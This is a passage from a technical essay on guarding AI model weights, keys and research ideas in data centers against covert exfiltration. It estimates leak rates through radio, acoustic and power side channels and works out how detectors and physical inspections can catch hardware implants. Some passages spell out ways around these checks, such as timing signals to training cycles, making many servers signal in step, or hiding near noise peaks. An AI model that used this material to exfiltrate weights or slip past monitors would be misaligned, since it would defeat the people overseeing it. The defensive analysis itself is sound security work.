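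The limit also has to apply to the whole building. The hypothetical hall would contain 125 eight-rack units, and each could leak 5 kilobits per second without exceeding the limit on its own. If all of them leaked at that rate, and an attacker could receive every signal and have each unit send a different part of the model, the attacker would have the full-size weights in about ten days.

Even a cap that only slows a theft gives the defender more time to detect it. Suppose a defender has a 5 percent chance each month of noticing a leak. Over three and a half years, the chance of noticing it at least once is about 89 percent. Over the five months that compressed weights would take, the chance is 24 percent, and over the four minutes that a key would take, it is practically zero.

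A well-chosen cap on leakage can protect the weights of a large model, and other bulk data such as training sets, even if nobody detects the attempt, but no practical cap can protect a key. For a 256-bit key to take a year to leak, the defender would have to hold the whole building's leakage to about one bit every 34 hours. In the gigahertz-wide channel above, that rate corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about −143 dB.

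A thief with the key still needs the encrypted weights, which are as large as the originals and just as hard to get past the cap. But the SL5 draft lets large transfers leave on encrypted drives, and someone who has copied one of those drives needs only the key. Changing the key later does not help, because the stolen copy still opens with the old one. The draft mainly protects keys by storing them in a part of the accelerator that the server cannot read. If that fails, the defender has to detect the leak, or otherwise learn of it, before the thief gets hold of a drive.

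Research ideas are nearly as hard to protect with a cap. A page describing a new training method might be worth a great deal to a rival, and at 1 bit per second it would take 40 minutes to leave if compressed to a tenth of its size. RAND treats such insights as a separate asset from weights, defining five security levels for them and listing 44 ways to attack them. Rinberg and colleagues warn that their compression methods would also let a thief with access to a model extract more proprietary information per bit. For keys, ideas and small amounts of code, a cap can delay theft by hours at best, so sweeps, radio monitoring and telemetry remain necessary.

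### A cheating owner and an outside thief

MIRI's design depends on the attacker having a strong reason to avoid being caught. The essay calls this attacker a "covert adversary", a term from the 2007 cryptography paper *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Here it means an owner who has agreed to monitoring and will exploit any gap in it, but only where the risk of detection is low. Inspectors need to catch such an owner only once, which reverses the usual situation in computer security, where a single successful attack is enough.

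A simple model shows how much this matters. Let G be what the attacker gains by succeeding, L what the attacker loses if caught, and p the chance of being caught. Cheating does not pay if

p > G / (G + L)

If a country would lose nine times as much from exposure as it could gain by cheating, a detection chance just above 10 percent is enough to deter it. An outside thief may lose only a cheap device. If that loss is 1 percent of the gain, the defender needs a detection chance above 99 percent to deter the thief. Finding the device may not identify the thief, as with the bugged power strip, and the thief can try again.

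The tolerated leak rate also does not fully apply to an outsider who wants a key. A few kilobits per second are of little use to an owner secretly training a model or using one at large scale, because that work requires data to keep moving, but they are enough for an outsider to extract a key in less than a second.

In other respects, a company protecting its own models has an easier job than MIRI's inspectors. In MIRI's scenario, the owner can build hidden hardware into the servers, pipes or floor, and the inspectors have to check for it without learning the owner's legitimate secrets. Such a company chooses its suppliers, keeps its own records and can open any machine. An outsider has to get an implant or malware past those controls and then place a receiver within range.

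The limits on signal and noise are the same in both cases, so the same enclosures, filters and sensors can be used in both, and the rough cost of their parts still applies. The essay's priorities are also useful to an ordinary operator. If time is short, MIRI would start with the channels that are fast even without hidden hardware, probably radio emission from standard components and signals on power lines.

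## Can a covert signal be told from the normal noise of a full hall?

If noise is steady or predictable, a detector can subtract it and examine what remains, even when the noise is strong. Noise that changes in ways the defender can't predict gives an attacker the best cover, but few people have measured how a hall's noise changes.

### One microwatt among 10,000 servers

Suppose that an implant radiates one microwatt (−30 dBm) at 1 GHz, and that a receiver 10 meters away listens to a channel 10 kilohertz wide. To the thermal noise of −174 dBm per hertz, the width of the channel adds 40 dB, and the receiver's own electronics might add another 10 dB. The noise floor is therefore

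−174 + 40 + 10 = −124 dBm

In open space, a signal loses 20 log₁₀(4πd/λ) decibels, where d is the distance and λ is the wavelength, here 0.3 meters. The loss here is 52 dB, so the signal arrives at −82 dBm. That is 42 dB above the noise floor, which would make the implant obvious in a room with no other electronics.

A hall full of servers is different, and the legal limit on their emissions gives a rough idea of how different. According to eCFR's *Radiated emission limits*, the US limit for a Class A device, the category for commercial equipment, is 300 microvolts per meter at a distance of 10 meters for frequencies above 960 MHz. The radiated power that produces a field E at distance d in open space is

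P = E²d² / 30

which gives 0.3 microwatts. A single server can therefore legally radiate almost a third as much as the implant.

How much of that power interferes with the implant's signal depends on how the power is distributed across frequencies. Test laboratories measure emissions in this range 1 MHz at a time. If a server's emission is spread evenly across that megahertz, only 1 percent of it falls in the 10-kilohertz channel, but all of it might if the emission is a single tone from a clock.

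The noise of many servers adds up. In *System-Level EMI of an Artificial Router System With Multiple Radiators*, Zhang, Soleiman Meiguni and colleagues (2020) used an array of small antennas to imitate the emissions of a large internet router. When similar sources had the same frequency but random phases, their combined power grew in proportion to their number, an increase of 40 dB for 10,000 sources. They expected slower growth, equivalent to 32 dB, if the frequencies differed by a few kilohertz. The table uses the 40 dB figure, although one router to 10,000 servers is a long extrapolation.

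| Source | Power in the 10-kilohertz channel | Compared with the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | 1 microwatt | |
| One server at the limit, evenly spread | 0.003 microwatts | 25 dB weaker |
| One server at the limit, single tone | 0.3 microwatts | 5 dB weaker |
| 10,000 servers, evenly spread | 30 microwatts | 15 dB stronger |
| 10,000 servers, all tones in the channel | 3,000 microwatts | 35 dB stronger |

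These figures are worst cases. A server has to meet the limit at its noisiest frequency, so it radiates less at most others. The table also assumes every server is 10 meters from the receiver. Spreading the servers evenly around a receiver in the middle of the hypothetical 30,000-square-foot hall would reduce their combined noise by only about 2 dB in open space, but rows of metal racks would block some of the noise from more distant servers.

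Detection is still possible in the fourth row, where the implant's signal is about one-thirtieth as strong as the servers' noise. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1 percent would have an even chance of finding a continuous transmission in about half a second, according to the formula for energy detectors given earlier. But the signal raises the total power by only 3 percent, or 0.14 dB. If the noise drifts by more than that as jobs start and stop, the detector cannot distinguish the implant's signal from the drift, and measuring for longer will not help.

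Moving the receiver to within 1 meter of the implant makes the received signal 20 dB stronger, while noise from the rest of the hall stays about the same. Even with the noise of ten servers in the same rack, the signal would be about 5 dB above the total noise. A few receivers on the ceiling may therefore miss an implant that a receiver in each rack would detect.

### What people have measured in data centers

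No measurement of the radio noise floor in a working AI hall appears to be public. *The Hidden RF Crisis In AI Data Centres*, a trade article in Electronics For You, calls the noise floor "exceptionally high and climbing" and says operators seldom discuss it publicly. *Estimating Electromagnetic Emissions from a Site Installation with Multiple Racks* (Sun, 2021) considers a full simulation of a data center infeasible and instead predicts its emissions from measurements of a single rack.

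Engineers who wanted to run wireless sensors in data centers have measured how well radio signals travel there. In *CapNet*, Saifullah, Sankar and colleagues (2018) put small 2.4 GHz radios in the racks of a Microsoft data center. In a working cluster, they transmitted at −3 dBm from the top of a rack to a receiver inside a closed server tray at the bottom. The signal always arrived above −65 dBm, and at least 95 percent of the data packets got through. The signal therefore lost less than 62 dB, compared with about 46 dB over 2 meters of open air, so the metal and electronics added no more than about 16 dB of loss.

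If a one-microwatt implant in that tray transmitted along the same path, its signal would reach the top of the rack at −92 dBm or stronger, at least 32 dB above the noise floor of a quiet 10-kilohertz channel. In *RACNet*, Liang, Liu and colleagues collected at least 99 percent of the data from a wireless sensor network in a data center, despite what they called its harsh radio environment. These results show that a server's case does not necessarily hide a transmitter from a receiver in the same rack. They also suggest that data center noise does not drown out signals in every band, although neither study measured the noise or involved AI racks.

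Single, identifiable sources dominate radio interference indoors, according to a recommendation from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2016). If that is also true of data halls, their noise is a set of peaks with quieter gaps between them. A defender could list the peaks in the baseline and watch the gaps, where even a weak signal would stand out. However, an attacker who knew the hall would transmit next to a peak to make the signal harder to detect.

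### Metal racks and metal walls

Metal racks reflect radio waves, so copies of one transmission reach a receiver by many paths. Copies that arrive in step strengthen each other, and copies that arrive out of step cancel. At 1 GHz, moving an antenna by a few centimeters can turn a strong signal into a weak one. If no single path dominates, the chance that the received power falls below a fraction x of its average is

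1 − e⁻ˣ

An antenna at any one spot has about a one in ten chance of losing 10 dB or more to reflections. With two antennas at least half a wavelength apart, the chance that both lose that much is about one in 100. Reflections also make the baseline less stable, because opening a rack door or parking a cart in the aisle changes the signal paths.

Metal walls help by blocking outside signals. MIRI calculates that a millimeter of steel is about 140 times as thick as the layer that an 800 MHz signal can easily penetrate, and each of those layers weakens the signal by about 9 dB. In practice, nearly all the leakage comes through doors, vents and cable openings. With 100 dB of shielding, an outside transmission of −30 dBm at the wall would fall to −130 dBm inside, below the floor of the receiver in the example. If wireless devices were also banned, very few radio signals in the hall would come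 from anything other than its own equipment.

Radio astronomers already build shielded computing facilities. SKAO's *Central Processing Facilities* describes buildings whose shielding keeps interference from the electronics away from the telescopes outside. Metal walls also trap the servers' noise, which reflects until something absorbs it, so a metal-clad hall may be noisier inside than an ordinary one. It is unknown how much noisier an AI hall would become.

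### Signals from memory and drive cables

An implant's designer can choose a quiet frequency, but malware has to use whatever the server's own parts radiate. *BitJabber*, by Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, describes the memory channel mentioned earlier. Their program needed no special privileges and varied how it accessed memory, which changed the radio emission from the memory's clock. They tested it on two Dell desktops in ordinary offices. With the antenna close to the computer, they received 300,000 bits per second with less than 1 percent of the bits wrong. Through a concrete wall, with the computer half a meter behind it, they received 100,000 bits per second with an error rate below 0.5 percent.

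Metal limited the range much more than concrete did. With the computer in its metal case, the researchers could receive a usable signal from at most about 3 meters away. Replacing one metal panel with glass increased that to more than 8 meters. Background noise also mattered. Both the memory channel and an older one called GSMem did better overall on the desktop whose memory ran at 667 MHz, partly because a strong unrelated signal near 800 MHz interfered with the other desktop, whose memory ran at that frequency. GSMem's inventors had reported an error rate of 0.087 percent at 1,000 bits per second. Zhan and colleagues measured a higher rate, 4.7 percent, probably because they used cheaper equipment in a noisier place. Through the wall, they measured 38 percent. Yu, Fu and colleagues similarly criticize most demonstrations of memory channels for assuming an ideal radio environment and a fixed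 layout.

A monitor near the computer would probably detect the memory channel. Zhan and colleagues write that the signal is clearly visible in the spectrum while the program runs, and they recommend watching the frequencies around the memory clock. Detection would be harder in a hall, where thousands of servers run memory at the same nominal frequency. Ordinary programs also create similar patterns when they access memory at regular intervals, as training programs constantly do.

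A defender would need about 120 receivers to do this in the hypothetical hall if each one covered a radius of 3 meters. The true number is probably higher, because the defender's receivers, unlike the attacker's, could not recognize the signal's pattern. Because the range is short, the attacker would also need a receiver within a few meters of the server.

The drive-cable channel in *SATAn* is far slower and weaker. Guri sent 1 bit per second at around 6 GHz from three desktop computers with closed metal cases. On the best of them, the error rate rose from 1 percent at 30 centimeters to 5 percent at 90 centimeters and 15 percent at 120 centimeters. The signals from the other two were usable only within about 30 centimeters. Sending a 256-bit key, with the extra bits for synchronization and error checking, would take more than five minutes.

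Heavy use of the processor or memory did not weaken the signal from the drive cable, but copying files reduced its signal-to-noise ratio from 15–20 dB to about 5 dB. A server busy reading training data would therefore be a poor transmitter. Many AI servers lack this type of cable because their solid-state drives use a faster connection.

Guri doubts that an outside radio monitor would catch the drive channel. Every read or write produces emissions in the same range, so he expects false alarms and a low detection rate unless the defender knows the exact shape of the signal. The drive channel can carry only small secrets over very short distances. The memory channel sends far more data but probably leaves a more visible trace.

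### Sixty thousand fans

In the measurements described earlier, most server rooms were between about 70 and 83 dBA. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* gives about 70 dBA for cooling equipment. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026), a paper about the health of people who live nearby, calls the noise "a poorly characterized exposure" in its subtitle.

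Detection depends on the pitch of the noise as much as its loudness. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* puts the main tones of server fans between 166 and 700 hertz, and air conditioning noise below 200 hertz. If each of the 10,000 servers in the hypothetical hall had six fans, with tones spread evenly across that range, there would be more than 100 tones in every hertz, and a microphone on the ceiling could not separate them. Inside one rack, the tones of the 60 nearest fans would be about 9 hertz apart on average, and the 250 rpm change in the earlier example would shift a fan's tone by 29 hertz. A microphone in the rack might therefore pick out one fan, if the neighboring racks do not drown it out.

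Hall noise would best hide slow changes in the speed of one fan, like those in the earlier fan experiment. It would hide an ultrasonic transmitter much less well. The purpose-built devices that MIRI cites worked between 55 and 400 kilohertz, far above the main fan tones. A suitable microphone could detect one, but only if no metal panel stood between them, since MIRI estimates that a single panel weakens airborne ultrasound by about 88 dB. Power supplies also produce some ultrasound, so this band needs a baseline too.

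### The pulse of a training run

AI training produces unusually regular power noise. Thousands of accelerators calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results, so the hall's demand rises and falls in step. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a cycle of about 0.4 hertz, or one every 2.5 seconds, in a year of grid measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility. Engineers first mistook it for a stability problem in the grid.

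Faster variations occur within these cycles. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 hertz during the high-power phase of training. According to the paper, swings should be smaller when a data center is running trained models, because fewer servers work in step. Power equipment also produces oscillations. Dominion recorded one of about 14.7 hertz that lasted roughly two hours, and the facility's owner confirmed that backup power units had caused it.

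Swings in power demand during training can hide a slow covert signal from a meter that measures the whole hall. If 80,000 accelerators each cut their draw by 500 watts at once, the hall's demand would drop by 40 megawatts. Malware that varied one server's power by 100 watts would cause a change 400,000 times smaller. An attacker could make the signal even harder to detect by timing it to match the training cycle.

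Detection is easier at the server. The power draw of its eight accelerators would swing by 4 kilowatts, so the covert 100 watts would be 2.5 percent of the swing. Subtracting the average of other servers running the same job removes most of the regular cycle. Sen Gupta (2023) shows that a defender may not need a meter on every server. Each power supply puts high-frequency interference onto the shared wiring, and the study used a single voltage sensor to estimate each server's power from that interference, with an average error below about 7 percent. It covered only ten servers, far fewer than the thousands in a full hall.

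The training cycle does little to hide the kilohertz signals used in the power-line experiments. An accelerator can change its power within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* explains that the power supply holds its input current for one or two mains cycles, so the whole facility's power takes at least about 50 milliseconds to change. The same smoothing might weaken a kilohertz covert signal before it leaves the server, though the experiments did not include AI hardware.

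Operators are already trying to flatten swings in power draw to protect the grid and their own equipment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that fills the dips by drawing extra power, which completely removed the training pulses in a large cluster. A flatter baseline makes a covert pattern easier to detect. But the program works by varying the servers' power, so malware that took control of it could signal through a process that investigators expect to see. In a separate test on one rack, the same team sampled power every three seconds. At that interval, a 2.5-second training cycle would appear as a 15-second one, so a defender would need faster readings even to record the baseline correctly.

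### 144 million scores a day

Dominion's engineers had one strange pattern to explain, but a detector that watches every server would flag far more. If it scored each of 100,000 servers once a minute, it would produce 144 million scores a day, and one error per million would mean 144 false alarms daily. If each took half an hour to investigate, they would keep nine people busy for eight-hour shifts, and the staff would probably start to dismiss alarms without checking them. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the strictest target in the SCISRS program, there would be 1.44 million false alarms a day.

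The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alarm threshold. If healthy scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average produces one false alarm per million scores, and a threshold of 6 produces one per billion. The higher threshold reduces false alarms to about one a week, but it also misses more covert signals. If a signal raises a server's score by 5 standard deviations on average, the lower threshold would catch it in 60 percent of the minutes in which it was present, and the higher one in only 16 percent.

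Requiring an anomaly to persist works better for long transmissions. The operator could accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a falsely high score each minute but raise an alarm only after three high scores in a row. The same calculation applies when three different sensors, such as radio, sound and power, must agree.

| Rule | False alarms | Chance of catching the example signal | What it cannot catch |
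|---|---|---|---|
| One score, one error per million | 144 a day | 60% | |
| One score, one error per billion | 1 a week | 16% | |
| Three minutes in a row, one error per thousand each | 1 a week | 92% | Signals too short to affect three scores |
| Three sensors at once, one error per thousand each | 1 a week | 92% | Signals that affect only one or two sensors |

The last column matters most for small secrets. The memory channel could send a 256-bit key in about 3 milliseconds and the power channel in about 3 seconds, so a rule that requires three minutes would always miss them. It could still catch the fan channel, which needs 17 minutes to send the same key. Requiring three sensors to agree is also strict, because a radio signal from memory may have no measurable effect on sound.

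The table optimistically assumes that errors are independent. A failing fan produces high scores for days. If each false high score had a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, the three-minute rule would produce about 18,000 false alarms a day instead of one a week. Sensors can also be wrong together, since a restarted job changes a server's power, heat, fan noise and radio emissions at once.

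A defender can deal with shared changes by measuring them. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) does this for the power grid, where one training job can move the load at three substations while the operator sees three separate alarm panels. The paper calculates how much of the total variation a single common pattern explains. This share is about 1/N for N unrelated sites and approaches 1 when the sites move together. In a data hall, a defender could use the same calculation to find the common pattern, subtract it and examine what is left for each server. An attacker who controlled many servers could exploit this by making them signal in step, because the defender would then subtract the covert signal along with the training cycle.

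### Receivers inside and outside

Comparing receivers on both sides of a wall removes false alarms from outside transmitters. If the wall weakens signals by 20 dB, a signal will be roughly 20 dB stronger at the receiver on the same side as its source, after allowing for distance. If passing phones, broadcasts and neighbors caused 90 percent of the 144 daily alarms, the comparison could reduce the total to about 14.

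Comparing readings from inside and outside the hall does not prevent alarms caused by the servers. The wall weakens a covert signal and the servers' noise equally, so a signal 15 dB below that noise inside the hall is still 15 dB below it outside. The comparison also misses some real signals. A strong broadcast can hide a weak signal on the same frequency, and a signal that never leaves the hall may still reach a phone or recorder hidden in the next rack.

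Heavy shielding makes monitoring from outside much simpler. If the walls provide 100 dB of attenuation, the one-microwatt signal would arrive at −182 dBm, far too weak to detect without extraordinary averaging, and the servers' noise would be undetectable too. Any server emission that the outside receiver did pick up would mean a door, filter or cable opening had failed. The defender would not need to decide whether the emission was covert, because the repair would be the same either way.

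### How large a trial would have to be

No public trial appears to have tested radio, sound or power detectors for covert signals in a working AI hall. A useful trial would record how a hall's noise changes over weeks of training, including changes caused by job restarts, repairs and failing parts, since these are the most likely causes of false alarms.

The trial would also need to be large. If a detector produces no false alarms in n independent scores, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one per million therefore takes three million scores from healthy servers. A trial that scored 100 servers once a minute would produce that many in three weeks. Showing that the rate is below one per billion would take all 100,000 servers for the same three weeks.

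## Can a hall full of electronics be physically searched?

A sweep team in an office looks for electronics in places that should contain none, but in a data hall it has to find one wrong component among millions of legitimate ones, and most of its instruments cannot tell them apart. Physical search still matters because no receiver can detect an implant that does not transmit. The dispute is over which parts of a hall a team can usefully search and how much a clean result proves.

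### Tools that fail among the racks

The nonlinear junction detector loses most of its usefulness near servers. Crypto Museum describes comparing harmonics as a way to tell electronics from rust, but this comparison cannot tell a spy's chip from the manufacturer's. A closed metal case blocks much of the detector's signal, and once an inspector lifts the lid, thousands of legitimate parts respond together. Because the signal fades steeply with distance, a legitimate chip 5 centimeters from the antenna responds 64 times as strongly as an identical implant 10 centimeters away. Mobility Engineering's *Remote Detection of Electronic Devices* (2018) gives a maximum range of about 2 meters and a typical range of 6 to 12 inches.

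Murray Associates' *TSCM technology* lists thermal instruments among a sweep company's tools, but they have a similar problem because a running server is full of hot spots. An implant that draws a tenth of a watt inside a 10-kilowatt server adds one part in 100,000 to the heat. In the earlier example of a server that warms its air by 15°C, the implant would add 0.00015°C. A thermal camera is more useful after staff have unplugged the server and let it cool, because anything still warm must have its own source of power.

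Opening a server avoids both problems but interrupts its work, and MIRI treats that downtime as inevitable. Stopping one server may pause a whole training run unless a spare takes over. Opening machines also gives inspectors the access an attacker would want, so a second person needs to watch them.

### Where the usual methods still work

The detector works best in a new hall before the racks arrive, when a team can pass it over every wall, ceiling panel, floor tile and cable tray, and any response is suspicious. The Air Force usually waits to search a building until it is in use, but it makes sense to search a data hall earlier for devices built into its structure.

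After the servers arrive, the same methods still work on walls, ceilings, cable trays, empty racks and plain power strips. Many data center power strips contain meters and network ports, so inspectors have to X-ray these strips and compare them with a clean one. Offices and control rooms need an ordinary sweep because people discuss secrets and type passwords there.

Pipe and cable entries are especially worth searching because every wire or fiber that leaves the hall must pass through one. MIRI points out that optical fiber is less than a millimeter thick and that an attacker could hide it inside almost any solid object. The glass contains no metal or semiconductor, so searchers have to find the fiber by eye.

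Technicians can test copper cables for hidden electronics without cutting them open. The patent *Surveillance device detection utilizing non linear junction detection and reflectometry* combines a search for harmonics with a search for reflections along the line. Its preferred method is to test a cable while it is connected to its normal equipment. In a hall, that equipment is full of semiconductors, so it may be better to use the patent's alternative of disconnecting the cable and attaching a matched load. Without the load, the large reflection from the open end could mask the small one from an implant. The test is less useful on high-speed cables that have chips in their connectors.

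Builders can also make a hall easier to search. MIRI suggests embedding the electronics of security equipment in clear resin filled with reflective particles, whose exact pattern inspectors have on record. It also suggests putting a plate of tempered glass under each rack, because the glass would shatter if somebody drilled up from a tunnel. To check a metal enclosure, an inspector can run a transmitter inside it and measure how much signal leaks out.

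### How many machines to open

Inspectors who cannot open every server can open a random sample. Suppose that an attacker has tampered with a fraction p of the machines. The chance that one randomly chosen machine is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of choosing at least one tampered machine is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one tampered machine, inspectors need to open about 3/p machines, where p is the share the attacker has tampered with. That is about 300 machines if the share is 1 percent, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1 percent. These numbers hardly depend on how many machines the hall holds, as long as it holds far more than the inspectors open.

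The formula fails when only one machine has been tampered with, because it allows inspectors to choose the same machine twice. Inspectors who open n different machines out of N have an n/N chance of finding the tampered one. With 100,000 machines, they would have to open 95,000 to have a 95 percent chance.

MIRI applies the formula to inspections under an international agreement and notes that the formula assumes every inspection finds a flaw if there is one. If an inspection finds an implant only half the time, the defender needs about twice as many inspections.

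| Tampered machines among 100,000 | Inspections needed if all succeed | Inspections needed if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 10 | 26,000 | 52,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 | Not achievable: opening every machine once gives 50% |

Random inspection works well against an attacker who needs many machines, such as an owner hiding a large training run or a supplier who has altered a whole production line, but badly against a thief who needs only one well-placed implant to steal a key. A team that opened 300 machines a month without repeating any would take almost 28 years to get through 100,000. Even if the team found every implant in the machines it opened, an implant would survive for about 14 years on average.

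Defenders are much more likely to find an implant if they choose machines by their value instead of at random. Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 machines store keys, manage other servers or handle outgoing traffic, and that an implant has an 80 percent chance of being in one of them. Opening those 500 gives up to an 80 percent chance of finding it, compared with 0.5 percent for 500 chosen at random. An attacker who learns the list may pick a different machine, so some inspections should remain random.

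### Comparing a machine with a clean one

Inspection is easier before installation, when a server has no work to interrupt and inspectors can send a suspicious part to a laboratory. But *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of attacks on circuit boards, warns that a check at one moment cannot protect a machine afterward. A hall therefore needs continuous checks as well as one-time inspections. If the continuous checks use their own first reading as the baseline, they can miss an implant added at the factory, because it is already part of that baseline.

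X-ray comparison is an established way to find counterfeit parts, and Thiergart and colleagues require X-rays for critical hardware. Harrison and colleagues note that X-rays can reveal components hidden between the layers of a circuit board. The hard part is obtaining a board known to be clean to compare against. If every board in a delivery has the same implant, comparing them with one another won't expose it. Manufacturers also change suppliers, so two boards without implants may look different.

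Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) reported perfect detection with an electrical method in *PDNPulse*. Nearly every active part of a board connects to its power wiring. With the board switched off, the researchers touched probes to that wiring and measured its impedance, or opposition to alternating current, at 1,024 frequencies between 300 kilohertz and 3 gigahertz. An added chip changes the resulting curve even when the chip is not running. Software compares the curve with those of genuine boards and flags any difference larger than their normal variation.

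In the main test of added chips on a commercial design, the method identified all five altered boards and raised no false alarms on five genuine ones. The boards were small hobbyist models, and each altered board had implants in three places, which made it easier to detect than a board with one. Five boards are too few to establish a high detection rate, because a method that missed 45 percent of altered boards would still have a 5 percent chance of finding all five.

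Other tests by the same team show that the method is sensitive enough that it could easily raise false alarms. It distinguished PC motherboards from two legitimate production lines that differed, as far as the researchers could tell, in a single transistor. On one type of development board, some genuine boards made in different weeks differed more from each other than from a board with a recycled chip, so no single threshold worked. The researchers' solution is a separate reference for each batch, which a data center would have to update whenever its supplier changed a part.

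Accuracy also depends on the number of measuring points. On the hobbyist boards, it ranged from 62 to 91 percent with one point and reached 100 percent with four. The PC motherboard had more than 30 separate power areas, so covering a large AI server completely would take many measurements. An implant could also avoid the power wiring by using its own battery or drawing power from a data line.

Harrison and colleagues criticize this field for testing each method on different, improvised examples. They know of no comprehensive study of how manufacturing differences and surroundings affect the results. Nobody can therefore infer a detection rate for AI servers from a perfect score on five small boards.

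Radio fingerprinting measures the signals that a device gives off. *Measurement Research Could Help Devices Tell You If They've Been Tampered With* (Horansky and Rezac, October 2026) describes NIST's work on it. Companies already use such signals to check phones for tampering, but each has its own method, and none knows how far off its results might be. In their laboratory, Horansky and Rezac measured fingerprints with more than 95 percent accuracy on 16 devices from various manufacturers.

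Those results concern phones and other wireless devices, which transmit by design. The article does not give separate rates for missed tampering and false alarms. If 5 percent of clean servers failed such a test, testing 100,000 of them would produce 5,000 false alarms. NIST is still working out how far a device should be from a wall and how to keep out interference, so for now the method is best used in a shielded room at the loading dock.

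*Anti-Tamper Radio* describes a system for servers in service, with antennas inside the case that continuously measure how radio waves reflect off its contents. Over 10 days in a running server, the system reliably detected a needle 1 millimeter thick inserted 40 millimeters into the case. In an empty metal box, it could detect a needle 0.1 millimeters thick inserted 16 millimeters. The system needs a battery because it treats any loss of power as possible tampering. Staff would also have to record a new baseline after every repair.

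Weighing is a much cruder check. An AI server can weigh more than 100 kilograms, so a one-gram implant would change its weight by less than a thousandth of 1 percent, about as much as a missing screw would. Weighing makes more sense for cables and plain power strips.

Firmware measurement checks whether an implant has changed the machine's code. As a server starts, a protected chip calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each piece of firmware and compares it with a value the manufacturer has signed. This is safer than reading the stored copy, because researchers have built an implant that changes the code on its way from the memory chip to the processor. A processor that checks the signature on the code it receives will not run the altered version.

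Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than 50 attacks on circuit boards and concluded that such checks, combined with encryption between chips, would prevent most of them. Encryption protects against a wiretapping implant of any size, because the implant collects nothing readable. Game consoles have tested such defenses in public for years. Hobbyists repeatedly defeated the first Xbox's security with added chips, mostly because of design and programming mistakes, but the researchers know of no such attack on the latest consoles.

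States have more resources than hobbyists and may be able to tamper with the inside of a chip, where the parts are a hundred to a million times smaller than those on a circuit board. Firmware checks also can't detect an implant that doesn't change the code and either contains its own microphone or monitors the power supply, so finding one still requires a physical search.

### The Supermicro dispute

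Nobody knows how often attackers put implants in servers, and the most famous report of such an attack is disputed. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added spy chips, some not much bigger than a grain of rice, to motherboards made by the American company Supermicro. According to the article, Apple and Amazon had found the chips in equipment they had bought. The chips allegedly attacked the baseboard management controller.

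In *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) recounts that Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report and that one of its named sources disavowed it. Supermicro (2021) adds that an outside firm it hired found no malicious chips. It also quotes the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence, who had both seen no evidence for the story, and says the NSA was "befuddled" by it.

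Bloomberg did not retract the article. In February 2021 the same reporters published a longer one, *The Long Hack*, based partly on accounts from 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, quotes the new article's account of an FBI investigation that began around 2012. Schneier, a security expert, had considered the original story plausible but probably untrue. *The Long Hack* quotes Jay Tabb, a former FBI official, but he declined to discuss the investigation. It also states that nobody had accused Supermicro or its employees of wrongdoing.

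Vumetric's *Supermicro spy chips, the sequel* (2021) lists three incidents from the second article:

- In 2010, the Defense Department allegedly found that code hidden in startup chips was making thousands of its computers send data to China.
- In 2014, Intel allegedly found that hackers had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
- In 2015, the FBI allegedly warned companies about an extra chip on one manufacturer's servers.

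Only the 2015 incident involved an added component. Even if all three accounts are true, a search for extra parts would have missed the other two incidents, though firmware checks might have caught them.

Supermicro called the new article a "mishmash" of inaccurate allegations and said the US government had never contacted it about any such investigation. Hackett noted that none of the alleged chips had appeared in public by then. In 2024, Harrison and colleagues still found the published details insufficient to analyze the implant. Harrison works for Bloomberg L.P., the news organization's parent company.

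Other researchers have built prototypes that do roughly what Bloomberg described. These show that such an implant is feasible, but not that anyone found one on a Supermicro board. Hardware expert Bunnie Huang doubted the story partly because its implants were recognizable. A real one could look like an ordinary component, according to Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation of how hardware implants and supply chain hacks* (2019). If he is right, inspectors cannot rely on looking for an odd part.

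The story still had real effects. Supermicro moved manufacturing out of China because of customers' concerns, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Years later, Bloomberg doubles down on disputed Supermicro supply chain hack story*. Harrison and colleagues list 13 papers on tamper detection that cite the 2018 article as a reason for their work, and Zhu and colleagues mention the implants as established fact. A defender should not use the story to estimate how many servers have implants.

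### What to search first

A defender with limited time should search wherever an hour is likely to prevent the most harm. A rough score for each area is

S = h × q × L / t

where h is the chance that an implant is there, q is the chance that a search would find it, L is the loss it could cause, and t is the time the search takes. Suppose that a server holding keys has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an implant, and that a four-hour inspection would find it 80 percent of the time. An ordinary AI server might have a 1 in 100,000 chance, and an eight-hour inspection might succeed half the time. Even if the possible loss were the same, an hour spent on the key server would be worth 320 times as much. These inputs are guesses, but the order would survive large errors in them.

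| Priority | What to search | Reason | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Servers that store keys, manage other machines or connect to outside networks | One implant may be enough | Open and compare every one before installation and after repairs |
| 2 | Pipe, cable and duct entries, and walls shared with outsiders | Hidden wires and fibers have to cross them | Visual search, junction detector, cable tests |
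| 3 | Control rooms, offices, the loading dock and the spare parts store | People discuss secrets, or parts sit unattended | Ordinary sweep, seals and inventory checks |
| 4 | Power strips, cable trays and empty racks | Easy to reach and quick to search | Junction detector, X-ray for strips with electronics |
| 5 | Ordinary AI servers | Numerous and slow to search | Sample each delivery, check firmware at every start, open some at random |

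A server would move up the list if its telemetry looked wrong or it had been out of the operator's control for repair.

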